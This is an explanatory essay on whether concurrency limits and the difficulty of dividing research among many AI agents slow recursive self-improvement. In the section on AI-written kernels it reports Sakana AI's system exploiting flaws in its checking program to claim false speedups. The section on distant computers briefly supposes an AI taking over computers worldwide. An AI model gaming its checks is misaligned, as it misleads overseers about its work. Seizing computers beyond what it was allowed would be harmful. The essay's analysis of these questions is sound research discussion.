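Even a flawless concurrent program gains little from extra processors if too much of its work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law sets that limit for a fixed amount of work, but people with a more powerful computer rarely leave the work fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, observed that scientists at Sandia National Laboratories used bigger machines to run more detailed simulations, and waited about as long as before. Loading the program and other sequential parts took no longer than they used to, so almost all the additional work was of the kind that divides well. For N processors, this gives:

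scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

Here s is the share of the parallel machine's running time spent on sequential work. With 1,024 processors and s at 0.4%, the speedup is 1,020. If sequential work instead takes 0.4% of the running time of a fixed job on one processor, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of only 201. Gustafson's group achieved speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 on three physics simulations with 1,024 processors.

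*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* shows with an example that the two laws are consistent. Suppose a job on ten processors spends 60% of its time on sequential work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. Putting 60% into Amdahl's formula gives 1.6, but this is a mistake, because that formula requires the sequential share of the time on one processor. One processor would need 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units of time, of which the sequential 0.6 is 13%. With 13%, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The practical difference is whether people use new processors to finish the same job sooner or to take on a bigger one.

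The results of a job improve more slowly than the amount of work in it grows. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), the work in many scientific problems grows faster than their size. For instance, if two matrices each have twice as many rows and columns, multiplying them by the standard method takes eight times as much work. A thousand times as many processors can therefore multiply matrices with only ten times as many rows and columns in the same time, even if every processor is fully busy.

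### The argument about self-improvement

Maxwell's *Why AI may not foom* makes the convenient assumption that an AI with twice as much hardware could search for improvements to itself twice as fast, because the search would divide perfectly among processors. One commenter replied that perfect division is physically impossible, since information takes time to travel between processors. The commenter accepted that some problems come close if the computer isn't too big, but added that cleverer methods generally divide less well. An exhaustive search is easy to divide because each processor can try different possibilities, but it scales terribly. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, a thousand times as many processors can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Cleverer methods use what they have already found to decide where to look next, so some steps must wait for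 others.

Together with the difficulty of concurrent programming, this suggests an argument against rapid self-improvement through hardware:

1. An AI that acquires more hardware gets more processors, not faster ones.
2. It can use them to improve itself only through concurrent software.
3. Concurrent software is hard to write correctly.
4. Added hardware therefore yields less self-improvement than its size suggests.

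New hardware is parallel, but people disagree about whether this is a handicap. Yudkowsky has argued that a machine that can perform a billion sequential operations per second should need fewer total operations than a brain, which can perform only about 100. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one without much waste, whereas some serial tasks are extremely inefficient on parallel hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a good reply, which is that a processor executing one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of a large chip's almost 100 billion transistors unused. Parallel algorithms are harder to design and need somewhat more total work, but they can use the whole chip. The brain is also evidence that general intelligence doesn't require fast serial steps.

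Chip design is a historical test of whether a technology that helps improve itself can keep improving after clock speeds stall, because engineers design each generation of processors with software that runs on earlier ones. If this loop had depended on faster single cores, progress in chips should have slowed soon after clock speeds stalled in 2003. But transistor counts were still rising in 2009, when Sutter updated his chart. Either the design software had been adapted to run on many processors, or its speed was never the main constraint.

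The second premise applies to one large program but much less to many small ones. A company that wants a thousand AI researchers can run a thousand copies of a model on separate tasks, much as a web server handles a thousand visitors. The copies need concurrent software only where they share something, such as a codebase or a queue for chips.

### Why neural networks escape much of the difficulty

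According to *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, neural networks suit parallel hardware mainly because they spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Each number in the resulting matrix comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the result contains a million numbers, and a chip can calculate each one without using any of the others. The calculations also write to different places in memory, so there are no race conditions between them.

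Some concurrency remains inside the kernels that do this arithmetic. To save time, hundreds of threads copy a block of each matrix into fast memory that they share, and all of them must finish copying before any starts multiplying. Leaving out the instruction that makes them wait causes a race condition. But a specialist can write the kernel once and put it in a library such as PyTorch, and thousands of researchers can then multiply matrices with a single line of ordinary code.

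Researchers have also reduced the need for better concurrent software by changing the networks to suit the hardware. Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing until about 2017, read a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the words of a training text at once.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures for how much coordination still slows training on graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. With 8,192 GPUs, the training run used 43% of their theoretical arithmetic capacity. With 16,384 GPUs and the same amount of work in each training step, it used 41%, so doubling the hardware made training about 1.9 times as fast.

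The second figure matters more for self-improvement than the first. Software that always wastes 57% of its hardware still does ten times as much work with ten times as many chips. Concurrency becomes a more serious limit only if the wasted share rises as the hardware grows. If every doubling reduced efficiency as much as this one did, a thousandfold increase in chips would still produce a little over 600 times as much work. That loss is real, but it would hardly determine whether progress accelerates.

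Libraries don't remove every fault that is hard to reproduce. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that made some of Claude's answers worse. To choose the next piece of text, the software had to compare probabilities spread over many chips. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different options as the most likely, and sometimes the software dropped the most likely option altogether. The fault appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on. It was as hard to reproduce as a race condition, though it wasn't one, and it lay beneath code that looked ordinary.

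### Where more chips stop helping

Communication becomes a problem when chips have to work on the same training step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes some of the examples. The chips then average their proposed adjustments to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. If they pass these adjustments around a ring, each chip sends roughly twice the data in a full set of adjustments, however many chips take part. But the number of rounds grows with the size of the ring, and every chip waits for the slowest. Failures also become more frequent as chips are added. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, although Meta still kept it training more than 90% of the time.

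Concurrent software is even harder to write when the computers are far apart. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and a 3-gigahertz processor completes 150 million clock cycles in that time. An AI that took over computers around the world could therefore not simply use them as one giant machine. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* roughly estimates that, without very efficient methods for training across such distances, the useful computing power would be 10 to 100 times smaller.

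Better networks can't remove a limit that comes from the statistics of training. Chips can share out the batch, the set of examples that the model processes before each adjustment, so a larger batch gives more chips something to do. An adjustment based on few examples is unreliable, and adding examples improves it. Once the batch is large enough, however, further examples mostly confirm what the others have already shown. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with two formulas:

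steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples needed = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and S_min and E_min are the minimum numbers of steps and examples needed to reach a given level of performance.

| Batch size relative to the critical size | Steps relative to the minimum | Examples relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
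| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If a company training at the critical batch size uses ten times as many chips to process batches ten times as large, it finishes only 1.8 times as fast, and its computing bill rises 5.5-fold. Another tenfold increase cuts the training time by a further 8%. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size ranges from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for learning the video game Dota 2, and that it grows as training proceeds. Harder tasks therefore leave more room for parallel work. A laboratory that has reached the limit can use extra chips to train a bigger model or run several experiments at once, but it can't keep shortening the same run by adding chips.

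Text generation is even harder to parallelize. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it must choose each token before it can choose the next. This directly affects recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that do research do much of their thinking by writing long chains of reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes nearly 17 minutes, no matter how many other chips the company owns. Dividing the model among several chips speeds up each token, but only until the chips spend most of their time communicating.

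Extra capacity is easier to use for generating more texts than for generating each text faster, because fetching data from memory is slow compared with arithmetic. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that a high-end GPU can perform about a thousand arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. When the GPU produces a single token for a single text, it uses each parameter it fetches for just one multiplication and one addition, so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all of the time. If it works on hundreds of texts at once, it can use each parameter hundreds of times before fetching the next.

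Engineers can partly avoid the delay of generating tokens one at a time. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first rejection and adding one of its own. If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 0.8, a draft of four yields an average of 3.4 tokens per check, and even an endless draft would yield only five. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that this method made generation two to three times faster without changing the quality of the output. Such methods and chips with faster memory can reduce the time a chain of reasoning takes, but buying more of the same chips mainly lets a company run more AI researchers at the same speed.

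### How well AI writes parallel code

Early tests suggested that concurrent code was as hard for language models as it is for people. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 420 tasks from the ParEval collection. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved about 76% of the sequential tasks on its first attempt but only 40% of the parallel ones. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 tasks that require writing GPU kernels that are both correct and fast. The best models of the time matched the speed of the standard PyTorch code in fewer than 20% of the tasks. The models in both papers are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

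AI was already improving its own kernels by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. This system has language models propose changes to a program, measures the results and builds on the best versions. One of its tasks was to decide how to cut large matrix multiplications into blocks for the chips that train Google's Gemini models. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with its solution than with the rules Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of expert work to days of automated experiments.

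Amdahl's law also explains why making a kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%. The speedup saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the operation transformers use to relate the words of a text to one another, by up to 32.5%. These are useful gains over strong baselines, and Gemini helped speed up its own training. But they are small next to the yearly growth in chips, and they can't continue indefinitely, since no kernel can run faster than the hardware allows.

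Writing kernels suits AI particularly well because a program can easily check the results, by comparing a kernel's output with that of a slow but trusted version and timing both. But these checks can fail. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made many kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that the system had exploited flaws in the program that checked its work. One kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup was three times slower than the original, and Sakana acknowledged the problem. Race conditions can also escape the checks, even when the system exploits nothing, because a kernel that is wrong once in a million runs will pass almost any short test.

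Larger systems are harder to check, and AI is less reliable at building them. Software that serves a model to users has to schedule requests, move data between chips and recover from failures at the same time. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents failed at most of the complex coding tasks on such inference systems. The failures may have had many causes besides concurrency, but they occurred at a company with some of the best coding agents, on software it needs to run more AI researchers.

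AI may eventually write concurrent software better than people have, partly because it can work with tools that most programmers avoid. Lee thought that safer alternatives to threads hadn't spread mainly because programmers were attached to familiar languages. A coding agent can switch languages easily, although it will usually be better at those with plenty of examples to learn from. Rust, for example, rejects most programs in which two threads could change the same data at once, though it doesn't prevent deadlock. Agents can also run tools that search systematically for harmful interleavings, which people often find too laborious to set up. These methods would help most at companies that have relaxed human review, because a reviewer who skims a change is very unlikely to notice a race.

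For now, the difficulty of writing concurrent software moderately reduces the gains from added hardware but does little to stop companies from using it. The difficulty is most limiting for new infrastructure, and AI is already reducing it for kernels. The sequential steps in training and reasoning are a firmer limit, because even perfect code can't run them in parallel. Extra chips mostly provide more AI researchers rather than faster ones, so the value of those chips depends on how well many researchers can divide the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this separate constraint to the usual model of recursive self-improvement.

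## Adding labourers: how far research can be divided among more workers

Epoch AI's constraint comes from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A company that builds and staffs an identical second factory will produce at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that find the same algorithm have found only one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

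AI may soon greatly increase the amount of research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research for about what today's systems cost to run, a single frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. How much a thousandfold increase in labour would help depends on how well the work can be divided.

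### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a rule now called Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Someone also has to divide up the remaining work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

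A group of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Suppose each person spends 1% of their working time keeping up with each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, and fifty do the work of 25.5, which is about the most any group can do. A hundred people do the work of one, because each spends 99% of their time keeping up with the others.

Organisations avoid this by leaving most pairs of people unconnected. Ten teams of ten, whose leaders also confer, need only 495 links for the same hundred people. Brooks was also writing about late projects, in which newcomers have no time to make up for the time spent training them. Newcomers usually do make up for it on a project with years to run.

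*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same pattern among AI agents that build web applications. Average token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a team of sixteen that uses more tokens per agent might still finish sooner or build something better.

### What the penalty λ leaves out

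The growth equation represents all these losses with one parameter, the parallelization penalty λ. At λ = 0.4, near the harsh end of what forecasters assume, fifty times as many researchers make progress about 4.8 times as fast (50^0.4). At the more usual value of 0.7, progress is about 15 times as fast. With a thousand times as many researchers, the speedup is 16-fold at λ = 0.4 and 126-fold at λ = 0.7, if the computing power for experiments keeps up. These losses are large, but a 16-fold acceleration of AI research would still be extraordinary.

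Duplication alone can produce a penalty of this kind. Suppose that 100 discoveries are within reach of present knowledge, all equally attractive, and that each team picks one without knowing the others' choices. Ten teams will make 9.6 different discoveries on average, 100 teams will make 63, and 1,000 teams will almost certainly make all 100. A coordinator who assigned the topics could get all 100 discoveries from 100 teams, but any further teams would have to wait for topics that build on those discoveries.

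A constant λ describes the early part of this curve but not the end, because any constant λ above 0 implies that adding enough people can make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.4, for example, a company with about 630 billion times as many engineers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes side by side. Better robots might later make it possible to rebuild the whole factory quickly. The limit on how many engineers the factory can use therefore depends on its tools,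 and can rise as they improve.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that lets researchers divide work, carry it out simultaneously, coordinate and recombine the results, from a simulator to the software that manages a team of AI agents. In his model, which he sets out formally in the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the scarcer of two things determines the useful effort:

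effective research effort = min(raw research effort, parallelization technology)

He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than parallelization technology, which would explain why economists could leave that technology out of their models. Automation might reverse this by suddenly making researchers abundant.

Suppose raw effort rises in proportion to software efficiency A, as before, and parallelization technology rises as A^φ. Once the ceiling limits effective effort, the growth equation gives a growth rate for A proportional to A^(λφ − β) rather than A^(λ − β). The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the values that earlier gave an accelerating loop, and again assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

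| φ | Growth rate of efficiency | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | accelerates as in the usual model | 3.4 months |
| 0.8 | accelerates more slowly | 7.3 months |
| 0.67 | stays constant | 12 months |
| 0.5 | falls | 22 months |

In Trammell's model, the usual result stands if parallelization technology grows at least as fast as research effort. If it grows more slowly than effort but still outpaces the rising difficulty of research, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with that difficulty, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Automation may have raised that rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. If parallelization technology does worse still, growth slows, as the bottom row of the table shows. An explosion in this model therefore still requires r to exceed 1, but that is no longer sufficient.

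The table assumes that the ceiling limits effort from the start, but the ceiling may be far above current effort. Suppose that a laboratory could at first use 1,000 times as many researchers as it has productively. If the ceiling never rises, research effort reaches it after ten doublings of efficiency. If φ is 0.5, effort needs twenty doublings, and if φ is 0.8, it needs fifty, by which time software would be about a quadrillion times as efficient and something else would surely have stopped the loop. Trammell's argument shows that there is a ceiling, but nobody has measured its height or how fast it rises, so he is right to conclude only that the constraint won't necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion.

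He gives two reasons why AI research can't absorb unlimited effort at once. First, experiments, like training runs, contain steps that must happen in order. A laboratory can't avoid this by trying every possibility at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter is a single bit. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store large enough to hold them all. Second, thinking needs coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions deserve more work.

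### Copies need no onboarding, but they make the same mistakes

AI systems doing research should be far easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a model start with identical weights and can start with identical context, so a laboratory can duplicate an agent that has already read the codebase. This removes the main drawback Brooks saw in adding staff, which is the time experienced workers spend teaching newcomers. The copies can also exchange code and complete experiment logs without meetings. Trammell accepts these points and expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large, one-time jump in how many can work together. He adds that AI models presumably won't leave to found rival companies, as people do. Values of λ estimated from human research may therefore be too low for AI.

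But identical weights also produce correlated errors. Trammell suspects that a hundred copies of Einstein would have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together, because all the copies would have shared the same biases. As a rough guide, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion of n judges is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, a hundred copies are as reliable as 3.3 independent judges, and a million copies are hardly more reliable. At ρ = 0.05, a hundred copies are as reliable as 17 independent judges, and a million are as reliable as 20.

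This formula applies when all the copies consider the same question, such as which experiment to run next or whether a result is sound. It matters much less when they work on different tasks. A hundred copies can write a hundred separate pieces of software, even if they would all have made the same mistake on any one of them. Correlated errors are therefore worst for research taste and review. Developers may be able to fix this by fine-tuning copies differently or letting them learn from different experience, and Trammell expects that AI teams will eventually be more varied than human ones.

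The AI company Prime Intellect saw similar narrowness in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In about 10,000 runs, its agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, could spend hours searching the same group of settings. More copies of such an agent would not obviously help. But it is hard to tell from these runs whether the agents lacked variety or ability.

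### Teams that share a fixed budget

Most experiments on agent teams compare a team with one agent that has the same total budget, so they measure what is gained or lost by dividing work without adding resources. The largest such study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks. The models worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team: separate agents whose answers were collected, agents under a manager, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Across 260 combinations, the results depended heavily on the task.

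| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial questions divide well because several agents can look into different kinds of information at once, whereas the Minecraft tasks are chains of steps. A single agent making a wall looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts it. A managed team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The messages between the agents used up tokens that they needed for thinking.

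Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. If it holds, stronger models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, but teams should still help with frontier research, because single agents often fail at it. In the same study, using teams raised the rate of failed tasks by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's much larger estimates of error amplification, 17.2-fold for separate agents and 4.4-fold for managed teams, are based on token counts and measure the extra work caused by poor coordination.

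Teams also do poorly on software in other tests. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a "curse of coordination", in which coding agents that cooperate do much worse than one agent given the same total work. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) finds that a team of specialists improving a machine-learning program is more fragile when several of them write the code, but better suited to complex restructuring if it has plenty of computing power. These studies used models from 2025 and early 2026, which are well behind the current ones, and better models may coordinate better.

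A newer experiment suggests that results depend heavily on how the work is organised. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave either one agent or four separate agents the same total budget to improve a program step by step. Four agents did better on three of four tasks, by 10% to 21%. On the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than one. Progress slowed in every arrangement because agents made smaller changes as their history of attempts grew.

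The remedy was to let the four agents see one another's programs and to periodically erase everything except the best program so far. This arrangement beat four separate agents on every task, including language-model training, where it reduced the error measure by about 2%. On one task, a team that had stalled gained 1.4% by carrying on and 9.2% by starting afresh, which cost about 60% as much. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. Still, the change improved parallelization technology at no added cost.

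### Teams that grow

The experiments more relevant to self-improvement add agents without taking resources from those already at work. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment at Meta, described in *AIRA2*, using 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each worker was an AI agent with its own GPU. A central program stored the solutions found so far and gave each worker one or two of the better ones to improve. The table shows the average percentage of human entries that the system would have beaten.

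| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 57 | 64 |
| 4 | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| 8 | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 55 | 64 | 65 |

Eight workers did slightly better in three hours than one did in 24, so over this range they were about eight times as fast, with hardly any penalty. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a lone worker gets stuck on one line of improvement, while several explore different ones. But going from four workers to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours. Eight workers who shared nothing reached about the same final result as a single worker, only sooner. The penalty in this experiment therefore rose from almost zero for the first few workers to almost total soon afterwards, so no constant λ can describe it.

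Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested up to 100 agents. They gave copies of a small open-weight model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including GPU kernels, a mathematical proof and a browser exploit, and counted only the best result. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams with a forum where any member could post what it had tried.

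Adding more separate agents soon stopped helping much, because the best score rises slowly as the number of agents grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above. In the experiment, 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents. The difference was greatest on the proof, where the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.

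On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a single team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The largest teams probably did worse because agents copied one another. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly through a small team, but in a large one it leaves nearly everybody working on the same idea. Appointing a manager made results worse on the three tasks where this was tested, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

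The exact position of the peak is unreliable because Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a better forum might have moved the peak. The decline is still a problem for both models of research described above, since the penalty λ and the ceiling each allow extra workers to be useless but not harmful. A sensible laboratory would avoid the harm by splitting the large team, as the researchers did.

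### What makes a task divide

A project at Anthropic included both work that was easy to divide among agents and work that was hard to divide. In February 2026, the company's researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost about $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could compile Linux. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work divided easily because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one huge program. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini, rather than the agents, came up with a solution. He had an established compiler process most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler process a random selection, so that different agents met different bugs. In Trammell's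 terms, this was new parallelization technology.

Trial and error also divides well when each worker has its own environment. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), four agents learning to make a robot prepare toast in separate environments reached a score of 92 in under five hours, while one agent with a larger budget scored 63 in nearly 14 hours. *ENPIRE* (2026) likewise reports that adding more pairs of agents and physical robots drastically cut the time needed to find a method that works. Each agent tested its own hypothesis and copied what had worked for others.

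AI research includes a good deal of this kind of work. When the software company SkyPilot let one agent run its experiments on 16 GPUs, the agent improved a small language model as much in 8 hours as a simulated one-at-a-time search did in 72. A ninefold speedup from 16 times the hardware corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. But SkyPilot only increased the number of experiments running at once, and a single agent still did all the thinking.

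Dividing the thinking among agents takes more care. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that work independently, agents that share their experience, and agents that share it and also have specialised roles. The GPU kernels written by agents with both sharing and roles took 2% to 28% less time to run than those written by independent agents. Sharing alone also did worse than sharing with roles in all seven comparisons. Roles presumably help by keeping agents that read the same reports from all drawing the same conclusion.

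### The experiment still to be done

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT's training more efficient, and recording how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. The fixed period matters because long projects also slow down as the easy improvements run out. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far investment can raise that size.

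Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of early December 2026. METR measured what people and agents achieve on NanoGPT for different amounts of money, but didn't vary the number of agents. Prime Intellect set agents to work on the speedrun, starting from a version that needs 3,290 training steps, compared with 2,600 for the best claimed record, but didn't compare different numbers of agents either. Wang and colleagues come closest, running 1 to 100 agents for a fixed 12 hours, but their scores are hard to convert into a rate of progress because many of their tasks have a maximum score. A full test would also have to vary agents and chips separately. Each extra worker in the Meta experiment came with a GPU, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain came from more thinking and how much from more experiments.

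The paper behind Trammell's report suggests a test that needs fewer resources and uses the history of the speedrun. If past improvements work just as well without one another, many people could have found them at the same time. If each helps only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to be found in sequence, however many researchers were working. *AutoScientists* (2026) offers slight evidence that dividing the work helps. On a similar training task, three teams of agents found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. The seven changes affected different parts of the program, from its starting values to its final learning rate, but testing whether they had to come in order would still require removing them one at a time and retraining the model.

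## Strengthening labourers: what the analogies say about raw intelligence

An employer can get more out of a workforce by hiring more people, getting them to work faster, or replacing them with better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superhuman minds similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014). A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Extra copies of a model provide only the collective kind, and experiments with agent teams suggest that the returns from adding agents can fall quickly. The case for rapid self-improvement therefore depends heavily on what faster and better AI researchers can do that extra copies can't.

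### Bricks and stones

Suppose an ordinary labourer carries 20 bricks per trip, and a builder wants to move a pile of bricks in half the time. The builder could use twice as many labourers, or the same number walking twice as fast or carrying 40 bricks each. For this job, one labourer strong enough to carry 40 bricks is equivalent to two ordinary ones.

Suppose the job is to lift a 300-kilogram stone with room for only four people to grip it. If an ordinary labourer can lift 50 kilograms, four of them can lift only 200. Adding a hundred more labourers wouldn't help, because they would have nowhere to grip, and neither would working faster. Four people who can each lift 75 kilograms can lift the stone. No number of ordinary labourers can replace them unless someone changes the job, for example by breaking up the stone or fetching a lever.

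Extra strength also doesn't help when the supply of bricks is the limit. If a lorry delivers 1,000 bricks a day to a crew that can already carry 1,000, a larger, faster or stronger crew will move no more bricks. The analogy is weakest here, because a better researcher may need fewer inputs, while a stronger labourer needs just as many bricks. A researcher with good taste may need half the experiments, as AI 2027 argued, much as a clever builder may design a wall that needs half the bricks.

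People have compared AIs to labourers in arguments about self-improvement for over a decade. In the comments on *Why AI may not foom*, one reader asked how powerful a human-level AI would be if it ran 10 or 100 times as fast as a person. Another replied that it would be about as powerful as 10 or 100 forced labourers, or slightly more, and that 100 forced labourers won't take over the world. A third objected that on most tasks, one smart person with 100 days would outperform 100 smart people with one day, and probably even 1,000, because most problems don't divide well. If that is right, speeding up one worker helps more than multiplying the number of workers by the same factor.

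Other commenters doubted that speed could replace quality. One argued that a task beyond someone's abilities will still be beyond them after 100 days. Another pointed out that neither speeding up a chicken's brain 10,000 times nor wiring 10,000 chickens together would produce a superhuman intelligence. The chicken example is convincing, but it transfers poorly to people, who can use 100 days to learn many tasks they couldn't do at first. One commenter made this point by suggesting that a single 10,000-year-old human might be able to take over the world.

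### When research is like the stone

Whether research resembles the bricks or the stone depends largely on whether people can check partial results and pass them on. Suppose a discovery requires 20 separate insights, and an ordinary researcher has a 50% chance of finding each one, while an excellent researcher has a 90% chance. If each person has to find all 20 alone, the excellent researcher succeeds about 12% of the time and the ordinary one about once in a million attempts. Roughly 136,000 ordinary researchers, each working alone, would together have the same chance of making the discovery as one excellent researcher.

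But suppose that anyone who finds an insight can prove it is right and share it with the others. Ten ordinary researchers then have a 99.9% chance of finding each insight and a 98% chance of finding all 20, so they do far better than one excellent researcher. This calculation assumes that different people miss different insights, which may not be true of copies of one model.

Some parts of AI research, such as speeding up kernels, are fairly easy to check in this way, so a large group of mediocre agents can build on one another's successes. A judgement about which research direction will matter in two years is much harder to verify. Until the results arrive, a group has no reliable way to tell its best member's opinion from the others'.

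Chess gives evidence for both sides. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who chose each of their moves by vote. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), uses the match as an example of how inefficiently human groups combine their thinking, and expects machines to do it better. Yet in 1997 Kasparov had lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that examined around 200 million positions a second, most of which a good player would have dismissed at a glance. An enormous quantity of fairly crude judgements did replace quality once a program combined them properly, and the voters had no comparable method for combining theirs.

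Standard growth models assume that quantity can always replace quality, because they add all research into one stock. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In these models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The parallelization penalty λ raises that number but can't make it infinite. If Radford achieves 100 times as much as one student and λ is 0.4, it takes 100,000 students to match him.

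Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is implausible for some of the work. A large class of students could have cleaned data and run tests. One of the 100,000 might even have proposed training a general-purpose language model, but the class would also have produced thousands of other proposals, and someone would have had to recognise the right one. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks an AI can perform from the amount of work it does on them, and extra copies increase only the amount of work.

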